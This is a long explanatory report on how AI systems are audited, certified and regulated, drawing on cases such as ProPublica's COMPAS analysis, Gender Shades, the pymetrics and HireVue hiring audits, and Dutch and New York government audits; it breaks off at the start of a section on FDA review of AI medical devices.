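# Auditing and regulating AI systems: how the first schemes work, what they found and how they compare

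## What it means to audit, certify or regulate an AI system

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against a stated criterion, and it ends in a reported finding. Certification adds a written statement from an independent body that the system or organisation meets a set of requirements. Governments regulate AI systems by writing binding rules and enforcing them. A rule may require a company to obtain an audit or a certificate, and sometimes the regulator does the checking itself.

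Auditing is much older than AI. The word audit comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it meant an official examination of accounts given orally. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Safety audits grew out of factories in the same century, after unions demanded better conditions. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment. In a well-known one from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Financial audits are meant to reassure investors, while audit studies are usually meant to expose a problem. The term "AI audit" is used for work with either aim.

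Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and employers interview the people near the top of the list. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the software company is the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and each employer is a deployer, which uses the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes hiring software in a list, drawn from the Act, of high-risk systems, which must meet the Act's requirements and be assessed before sale or use.

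Auditing an AI system, or understanding someone else's audit, requires answering six questions: who checks, what they check, what criterion they use, what access they have, when they check, and what happens as a result. Two audits of the same system can differ on all six, and then a clean result from one is weak evidence of what the other would find.

### The criterion

Much of the professional vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. A criterion is the rule, threshold or standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. It can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the organisation's own policies. Somebody has to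 fix it before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor does not know what evidence to collect. ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, include this point with the definition of an audit in *Conformity assessment* (2020).

Suppose the ranking program shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 24 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. This measurement becomes an audit finding only when a rule sets a minimum ratio. The program passes if the minimum is 0.75 and fails if it is 0.9.

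*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), defines four related terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation operating it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the provider's claim that it tested the program on 50,000 past applications. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both, and an audit is an assessment systematic enough to give others assurance that a claim is accurate or that a standard has been met.

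Some auditors use the word "audit" more loosely. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system or organisation with predefined standards, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, would reserve the word for compliance audits. They want criteria precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each, and an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A ranked list of risks is useful to the company that receives it, but an applicant or a regulator cannot learn from it whether the system passed.

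Mökander sorts criteria by source into technical, legal and ethical. Technical criteria concern properties such as accuracy and robustness. For example, a hiring program should not rank an applicant lower because the font changed. Legal criteria come from statutes, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In EU product law, a company can often show that it meets the legal requirements by following a harmonised standard. This is a European technical standard, and once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to conform with the law. Ethical criteria are voluntary principles, the company's own or those of a body such as the OECD. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, hired an outside auditor in 2021 to compare its use of AI in drug development with its published ethics principles. In practice these kinds of criteria overlap, since an auditor usually needs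 technical measurements to show that a hiring program breaks discrimination law.

### Who checks, and who vouches for the checker

In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product or organisation. In a second-party assessment, the customer does, as when an employer tries the ranking program on last year's applications before buying it. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does. The categories depend on control and interest, so ISO/IEC class a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control as first party, even if the consultant is not on the staff. Regulators are hard to place in this scheme, since ISO/IEC give those who enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, because they represent users, while ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

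In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays the auditor, which complicates the auditor's independence. Lam and colleagues would allow the same arrangement for AI if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They would also accept an auditor who has no contract with the company. An auditor can either test the system directly or leave the testing to the company and examine the quality of its evidence. Lam and colleagues, who carry out such audits at the firm BABL AI, prefer to examine the company's evidence, partly because it is efficient and partly because people who run tests themselves are badly placed to judge them impartially. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Examining the company's evidence also leaves much of the choice of tests to the company, which matters most when the audit criterion is loose.

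Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. The maker of a product can attest to this itself, which is called a declaration, or a third party can attest to it, which is called certification. Under EU product law, member states appoint conformity assessment bodies, called notified bodies, to carry out some of the checks.

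A certificate is unreliable if the certifier is incompetent or beholden to its client, so another body checks certifiers. Accreditation is an official attestation that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent and impartial. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body. That body assesses certifiers that apply to it, monitors those it approves, and restricts, suspends or withdraws the accreditation of any that cease to be competent. It works on a not-for-profit basis and may not sell certification or consultancy, or own shares in a certifier. The regulation also bars accreditation bodies from competing with one another, because competition would commercialise what the legislators called the "last level of control". A public authority therefore vouches for the accreditor, the accreditor for the certifier,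 and the certifier for the product or firm.

This chain of accreditation and certification already operates for AI. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has accredited the certifier BSI to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. BSI had to show competence, impartiality and a consistent approach. It has since added accreditation from a North American body to its British and Dutch accreditations (BSI, 2026). Each body attests only to what it has assessed, so UKAS's accreditation of BSI as fit to certify is not an assessment of BSI's clients.

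In the EU, each member state checks its national accreditation body, and accreditors from other countries also examine it in a peer evaluation with a published outcome. Peer evaluation also allows certificates issued in one country to be accepted in another. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the worldwide arrangement under which accreditors recognise one another's work. It replaced two older bodies, one of which, the International Accreditation Forum, announced the change in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025). Outside the EU, an accreditor's authority does not always come from a state, since ISO/IEC also allow it to rest on contracts or market acceptance. The sociologist Michael Power, whom Lam and colleagues cite, described a "regress of mistrust"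 in auditing, in which the public's doubts about a company turn into doubts about its auditor, who then needs auditing too. Accreditation shifts this problem to a few bodies that are easier to watch, but does not remove it.

### What auditors check, and what they can see

*Auditing large language models* describes three kinds of audit for the systems behind chatbots, and the same three kinds can apply to other AI systems. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. A model audit examines the trained model before anyone uses it for a particular purpose. An application audit examines a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it.

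A governance auditor examining the company that sells the ranking program would ask who can stop a release and what happens to complaints. Much of a governance audit concerns the management system, meaning the organisation's documented policies, roles and procedures for controlling a kind of risk. If the company has built its program on a general-purpose model bought from a frontier developer, a model audit would take place at that developer, and an application audit would test the finished program on the kind of applicants an employer gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats an audit of the downstream company as fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. An audit of the developer also depends on audits of downstream companies, because the developer has limited knowledge of what its customers will build.

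How much an auditor can find depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the usual grades:

- With black-box access the auditor chooses inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. Sending the ranking program pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name is a black-box test.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
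- With white-box access the auditor sees the whole system, including its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. The auditor can also train the model further to see what it will then do.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the company's own test results.

White-box access does not automatically include the last of these. An auditor might have every weight of the ranking program and still not know whose past hiring decisions it learned from. Companies worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

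*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor test new cases instead of relying on past records. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that black-box access is useful, but they consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on this question since 2023.

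### When the check happens, and what follows

Pre-market checks take place before a company sells a system or a customer uses it, and post-market checks take place while it is in use. Checking a system before it is used can prevent harm, but assessors have to anticipate the conditions of use. They can observe those conditions in a post-market check, but by then some job applicants, for example, may already have missed out on a job because a hiring system ranked them wrongly. Post-market checks may be done once, at intervals or continuously. Certifiers have long used systematic repeat checks, called surveillance, to keep a certificate valid.

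The consequences vary just as widely. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and public authorities in the EU can order a dangerous or non-compliant product off the market. But Lam and colleagues found that for most AI audits, neither the procedures nor the outcomes were published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. A statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, so a certificate can also carry less legal weight than its holder's customers suppose.

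### Why older methods fit AI badly

Auditing an AI system differs in several ways from both financial auditing and product-safety testing. A financial auditor compares transactions with records and accounting rules. A product-safety laboratory tests a sample kettle and assumes that others from the same line will behave the same way. Mökander finds the analogy with financial audits useful but warns that it "only goes so far".

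AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so an auditor cannot read the code of a CV-ranking model to find a line that penalises a gap in employment, as they could if programmers had written the rules by hand. The auditor has to infer the model's behaviour from its training data, internal workings or outputs, and there are far too many possible CVs to test them all. Verma and colleagues add that developers often document their data and design choices poorly, so the paper trail an accountant would rely on may not exist.

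An AI system's behaviour also depends on context. A program that ranks warehouse staff acceptably may rank nurses badly, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that no list of tests covers them all. Auditors developed their technical methods largely for systems with one function in a well-defined setting, such as reading radiology images.

Unlike a kettle, an AI system can change after it is tested. Its provider can retrain the model or connect it to new tools overnight, and some systems keep learning from the data they receive. A year-old audit may therefore describe a program that no longer exists. Even when the model stays the same, employers may find new ways to use it.

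The hardest problem is that there is often no agreed threshold. One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires the program to select equal shares of each group. Another, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant would get the same result if they belonged to a different group. A program can satisfy one and violate the other, and *Auditing large language models* treats the choice between them as a question of values that measurement cannot settle. Lam and colleagues also found no consensus in 2024 on how to conduct audits, which left auditors to devise their own procedures and made the quality of audits hard to compare.

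### Three checks of one hiring program

A bias test of the ranking program would measure whether it treats applicants of different sexes or ethnic groups differently, but not whether the people it favours do the job well. A management-system certificate would cover the provider's policies, roles and procedures for controlling AI risk, but not how the program ranks applicants. A pre-market conformity assessment would check the program's design, data, documentation and testing against the legal requirements, but not how a particular employer later uses the rankings.

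Mökander retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil that shows how much the choice matters. A woman with a competitive CV could not find work because a vetting system used by many recruiters had attached an alleged criminal offence to her file. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone with the same name and postcode. A bias test could easily miss such an error, because mistaken identity need not produce a gap between groups. An assessor who examined where the data came from would be more likely to find it.

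## 2016 to 2022: the first audits, by outsiders, hired firms and public bodies

The journalists, academics, consultants and government auditors who first audited AI systems each worked out their own method. What they could examine depended on open-records laws, commercial accounts, contracts or official powers. The audit that caused the longest argument began with a records request in Florida.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

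COMPAS is a commercial program, made by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail, and the program converted their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labeled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

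In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants. Its reporters did not have Northpointe's formula, so they audited the outcomes. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets. They chose two years because Northpointe's guide gives that period.

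For the main comparison, the reporters used data on 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score (the false negative rate).

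Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong criterion. Northpointe looked instead at the share of people with higher scores who went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own figures, this was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other critics tested a related criterion, calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to carry the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward County data and found that COMPAS came close to meeting both criteria. It failed ProPublica's criterion of equal error rates wherever she set the cutoff for high risk. The two sides could therefore accept each other's figures and still disagree about whether the score was fair.

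Chouldechova also showed why no adjustment to the score could have satisfied everybody. Suppose a program scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 400 in group B later reoffend. In each group, the program flags three quarters of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 375 | 300 |
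| Non-reoffenders flagged | 250 | 200 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 375 of 625 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 125 of 500 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 250 of 500 (50%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

Everything matches except the last row. Someone in group A who will not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as the same kind of person in group B. To close that gap, the program would have to miss more reoffenders in group A than in group B, or its alarms would have to mean different things in the two groups. The relationship is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

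FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, then FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the white base rate and the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for black defendants, the equation gives a false positive rate of 27%, compared with the actual 45% for black defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore remain even if the score had the same PPV and FNR for both groups.

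*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. The three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who go on to reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's estimates as well as a program's.

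The theorem does not determine which criterion an auditor should use. Kleinberg and colleagues explain why calibration appeals to decision-makers. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova showed that under a simple policy of longer sentences for high scores, unequal error rates produce unequal average sentences for people whose later behaviour was the same. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), by contrast, argues on philosophical grounds against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

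There were also problems with the data. ProPublica measured reoffending by arrests, so the base rates are distorted if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. The reporters had also applied the two-year cutoff wrongly. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculated that this mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate in their data set from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's headline finding held, but it affected the predictive values on which Northpointe relied. Anyone could make this correction because ProPublica had published its data, but Northpointe's formula never received comparable scrutiny.

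### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

The next well-known outside audit needed no records request, because any developer could send pictures to the software it tested. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling software that labels a photographed face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three products with the same black-box access as a paying customer.

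Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test set, because the existing ones would have hidden the problem they were looking for. In two widely used collections of faces, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. For the new set, they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for skin colour and for the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels. Official portraits have a steady pose and decent lighting, so the software would probably do worse on ordinary photographs.

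Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a company could have presented as good enough for sale. Buolamwini and Gebru then split the results by skin type and sex together:

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

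Splitting the results by sex or skin colour alone would have understated the problem. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men but misclassified a third of darker women. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the two researchers repeated the analysis on South African members only, whose pictures were of consistently good quality. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on that subset was on a darker-skinned woman.

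The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the maker before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper without company names, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days later, according to the follow-up, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months.

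The follow-up audit, published in 2019, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's gap was 31.4 points and Kairos's was 22.5, similar to the original gaps at the other three companies.

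This is suggestive evidence that public naming works, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved in the meantime. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. They did not have the test set, but the paper contained enough detail to rebuild it. *Saving Face* (2020) reported a later test, from October 2019, that also suggests naming works. It found notably larger gaps in gender classification at Clarifai, the only company in the sample that nobody had publicly audited for that task, than at its competitors.

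An auditor's small decisions can greatly change the result. IBM reported that its updated software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, whereas the follow-up counted every answer, as the original study had.

Improvement on one task also does not guarantee improvement on another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, during the US racial justice protests, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would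 not sell to police until there was a federal law. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the companies' decisions were voluntary.

### Hiring-software companies pay for audits

Companies that sell hiring software had a commercial reason to invite auditors, since employers worry about discrimination claims. One was pymetrics, a start-up that screened applicants by having them play short online games. For each client, it trained a model on how the client's current employees played, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. The company said every model passed the four-fifths rule before a client used it. Under this rule of thumb from US employment regulators, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the most-selected group.

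In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to check that claim. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, sets out the limits the two sides agreed beforehand. The auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the categories of race and sex. They would not test combinations such as black men or Asian women, although Gender Shades had shown two years earlier how much a combination can reveal. Nor would they assess whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, which as computer scientists they did not feel able to judge. This left them to check only whether the company's code did what the company said it did.

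On that question the auditors had far better access than ProPublica or Buolamwini and Gebru. They received internal manuals, the source code, and working files from seven completed client projects, one of which came with its full data, stripped of names. They did all their analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up so that no code could leak. They did not tell the company which tests they would run. They read the code line by line, then fed it deliberately skewed data to see whether it would approve a biased model. In every attempt the code either failed to train a model that passed or corrected for the bad data. They also watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had seen was the code in use. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit's scope.

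The auditors expected questions about their funding. They took the money as a grant to the university, paid in instalments that all arrived before they delivered their findings, and they kept the right to publish whatever they found after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem privately. They decided against working for free, because then only people with other income could afford to be auditors, and graduate students would be working unpaid. On a web page called *Algorithm Audits* they posted the contract, the budget, the work plan, the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor, and the report, without a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which the company had asked them to remove. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. That is an odd arrangement for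 a study of a company's honesty, even if the auditors wrote the original report alone.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. Critics of such audits object that the developer decides in advance which concerns the audit covers, so an auditor can confirm a claim without learning whether the product is any good. The auditors' answer to part of this objection was that the regulators themselves had proposed the four-fifths rule.

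*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows what the narrow question left out. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and when the study did the same, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against black applicants. That figure includes only positions with enough data on race, and counts only ratios below four-fifths that remained statistically significant after a correction for running many tests. About a quarter of all applications from black applicants went to positions that showed adverse impact.

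Pooling results across positions can hide a gap, because gaps in opposite directions offset one another. Suppose one employer's model recommends 30 of 100 black applicants and 50 of 100 white ones, a ratio of 0.6, and another's recommends 60 of 100 black applicants and 50 of 100 white ones, a ratio of 1.2. The combined figures are 90 of 200 and 100 of 200, a ratio of 0.9.

Individual models that had passed a fairness test also failed in use, which pooling does not explain. The most likely reason is the data pymetrics tested them on. It checked each model before release on a sample of people who had already played the games, and the people who later applied for a particular job may have played differently. The company also re-checked its models every year against real applicants, but Wilson and colleagues did not cover those re-checks. Both findings can therefore be correct, because the code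 ran the test as intended but the test was a poor guide to what happened to applicants. Bommasani and colleagues simplify by treating "do not recommend" as a rejection, while some employers used the scores in finer bands.

HireVue, a larger company that sells video interviews and automated assessments, hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, for its audit and announced the outcome in January 2021. ORCAA examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, largely by asking the groups affected what could go wrong. HireVue said publicly that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit was too narrow to support a claim about HireVue's products in general, and that it had not covered the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn the most criticism.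 HireVue also said in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. Readers had to accept HireVue's conditions before seeing the audit report.

ORCAA did what section one called a risk audit, but HireVue's press release read like the result of a compliance audit, and its readers could not have known the difference. Engler's longer Brookings paper, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, examined the first published audits of hiring software and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability. He wanted specific standards for what counts as an audit, and a regulator to enforce them.

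### Canada asks departments to score themselves

Governments were meanwhile buying and building such systems for their own use. In 2019 Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The main purpose of this first-party assessment is to decide how many precautions the department has to take.

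The questions cover either risk or mitigation. Risk questions cover matters such as the decision at stake, the people it affects, the data and the type of algorithm, and each answer adds points to a raw impact score. Mitigation questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting privacy experts or testing its data for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, it may subtract 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

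Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a benefit and, for simplicity, that the questionnaire offers at most 200 risk points and 50 mitigation points. The department's answers give 112 risk points, or 56%, which puts the system at Level III. It has 39 mitigation points, or 78%, so it gets no deduction. Under the 2019 directive, a human must make the final decision at Level III, the department's most senior official must approve the system, and applicants who are turned down must receive an explanation with the decision. If the department holds one more consultation and reaches 40 mitigation points, or 80%, it can subtract 15% of its 112 risk points, which leaves 95.2 points, or 47.6%. The system then falls to Level II, where the software may decide without a human, no special approval is needed, and applicants get an explanation only if they ask.

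The method costs little, happens before the system affects anyone, and attaches definite duties to the result, which neither ProPublica nor the pymetrics auditors could do. Its weakness is that officials who want to launch a system also answer the questions about it, and a single mitigation point can decide whether a human stays involved. The directive requires peer review by outside experts at Level II and above, but at Levels II and III one reviewer is enough, and the department can choose a contractor it pays.

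### The Netherlands Court of Audit examines nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, turned to algorithms in 2021. Its report *Understanding algorithms* found that ministers needed better scrutiny and quality control before they moved to more complex systems. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. The requirements cover ethics, privacy, IT security, the model and its data, and responsibility for the algorithm.

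A year later the Court used this framework to audit nine algorithms. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose both simple and complex systems that were in use, mattered to citizens or businesses, and carried a high risk of misuse. Because the Court chose risky cases, the failure rate cannot be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general.

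Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and another checks the regularity of benefit payments. The third helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive, which shows that an algorithm with serious consequences for individuals can pass.

Six failed, for fairly ordinary reasons. The police did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, and could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged them correctly. Neither that office nor the migration directorate had agreed with its supplier who was responsible for what. The agencies that handle housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses had weak IT controls. In six of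 the nine organisations, managers did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A bias test like the one at pymetrics would not have found the problems with IT controls and access.

The Netherlands Court of Audit can publish findings and make recommendations, but it depends on ministers to act. The responsible state secretary promised immediate action. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Court called their response "particularly worrying" in its press statement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

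Later Dutch checks found slow progress. In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Dutch probation service uses algorithms in some 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone will reoffend, as COMPAS does. Judges rely on the resulting reports for sentencing and early release. In February 2026 justice inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time and that one of its algorithms, Oxrec, did not meet the standards for government use, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

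### New York's comptroller audits the city, and returns

The New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audits state agencies and New York City. His first audit of the city's AI, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked at four agencies: police, education, buildings and children's services. He audited the rules around the software and did not test the software. He found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that each agency had worked out its own approach.

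City & State's *State comptroller* gives examples of this. Agencies reported 23 algorithmic tools to the city in 2020, but the city's public list contained 16. The education department had not reported a program that writes personalised lesson plans. The police pointed out that NIST had evaluated their face recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone in the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided what accuracy would be acceptable. The buildings department let the private inspectors who check façades use AI, and did not think it was responsible for overseeing them. Children's services did best, as it kept detailed records and had taken some steps against bias in a model that selects investigations for extra review.

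In April 2025 DiNapoli reached a similar verdict on New York State's own government. After examining four state agencies, he found that central guidance was inadequate and left a risk of irresponsible use of AI (NYPPL, *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a*, 2025).

On 27 August 2026 his office published a follow-up on the city. The 2023 audit had made three recommendations: adopt a single framework for AI, find the gaps in existing policy, and fill them. All three were "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to design a risk assessment. As of April it had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. It also lacked a complete inventory, and agencies reported their own tools and took part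 in risk assessments voluntarily, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A new law required it to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate these tools and handle public complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further.

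The follow-up is one of the few cases in which an auditor returned to check what had changed, and it had no more power than the first audit to make the city comply. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a separate audit in which DiNapoli also criticised the city's enforcement of its law on bias audits for hiring software.

### No right to look, and no duty to respond

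None of the outsiders or hired firms had a legal right to examine a private company's system. ProPublica obtained the scores under Florida's open-records law because a sheriff's office held them, but the law would not have helped it get data from a private employer. Bommasani and colleagues saw the pymetrics data only because the company agreed. The agreement barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research, but it protected proprietary information, and access ended on 31 December 2025. Public auditors can get into government offices, but they see less when an agency has bought its algorithm from a supplier, as the Dutch passport case showed.

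When auditors need a company's consent for access, the company can also limit the questions they ask. Wilson and colleagues published their limits in full, so a careful reader could see how little "passed" covered. HireVue did not have to be as open, and either company was free to choose an easier criterion or commission no audit at all. The Court of Audit and the Comptroller chose their own cases and criteria, but their remit covered only government.

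The consequences of these audits depended mostly on publicity. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had competitors and customers who read the news, and they changed their products within months. Defendants in Broward County could not choose which tool scored their risk, and neither Northpointe nor the county had to do more than rebut ProPublica's findings.

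## 2018 to 2026: regulators review AI medical devices before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, normally has to authorise diagnostic AI software before a company can sell it in the United States. HireVue and pymetrics, by contrast, could choose whether to have an outside check. The company still runs the tests, but the FDA's reviewers judge the results, and the agency can ask for more evidence or refuse authorisation.

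The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. By September 2026 its public list contained 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). About three quarters are for radiology.

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the software Congress has excluded from that definition, including programs for hospital administration and wellness apps unrelated to disease. Congress also excluded some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

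### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II. A device's risk and novelty determine which review route it takes. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024 had taken each route.

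| Route | Which devices take it | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
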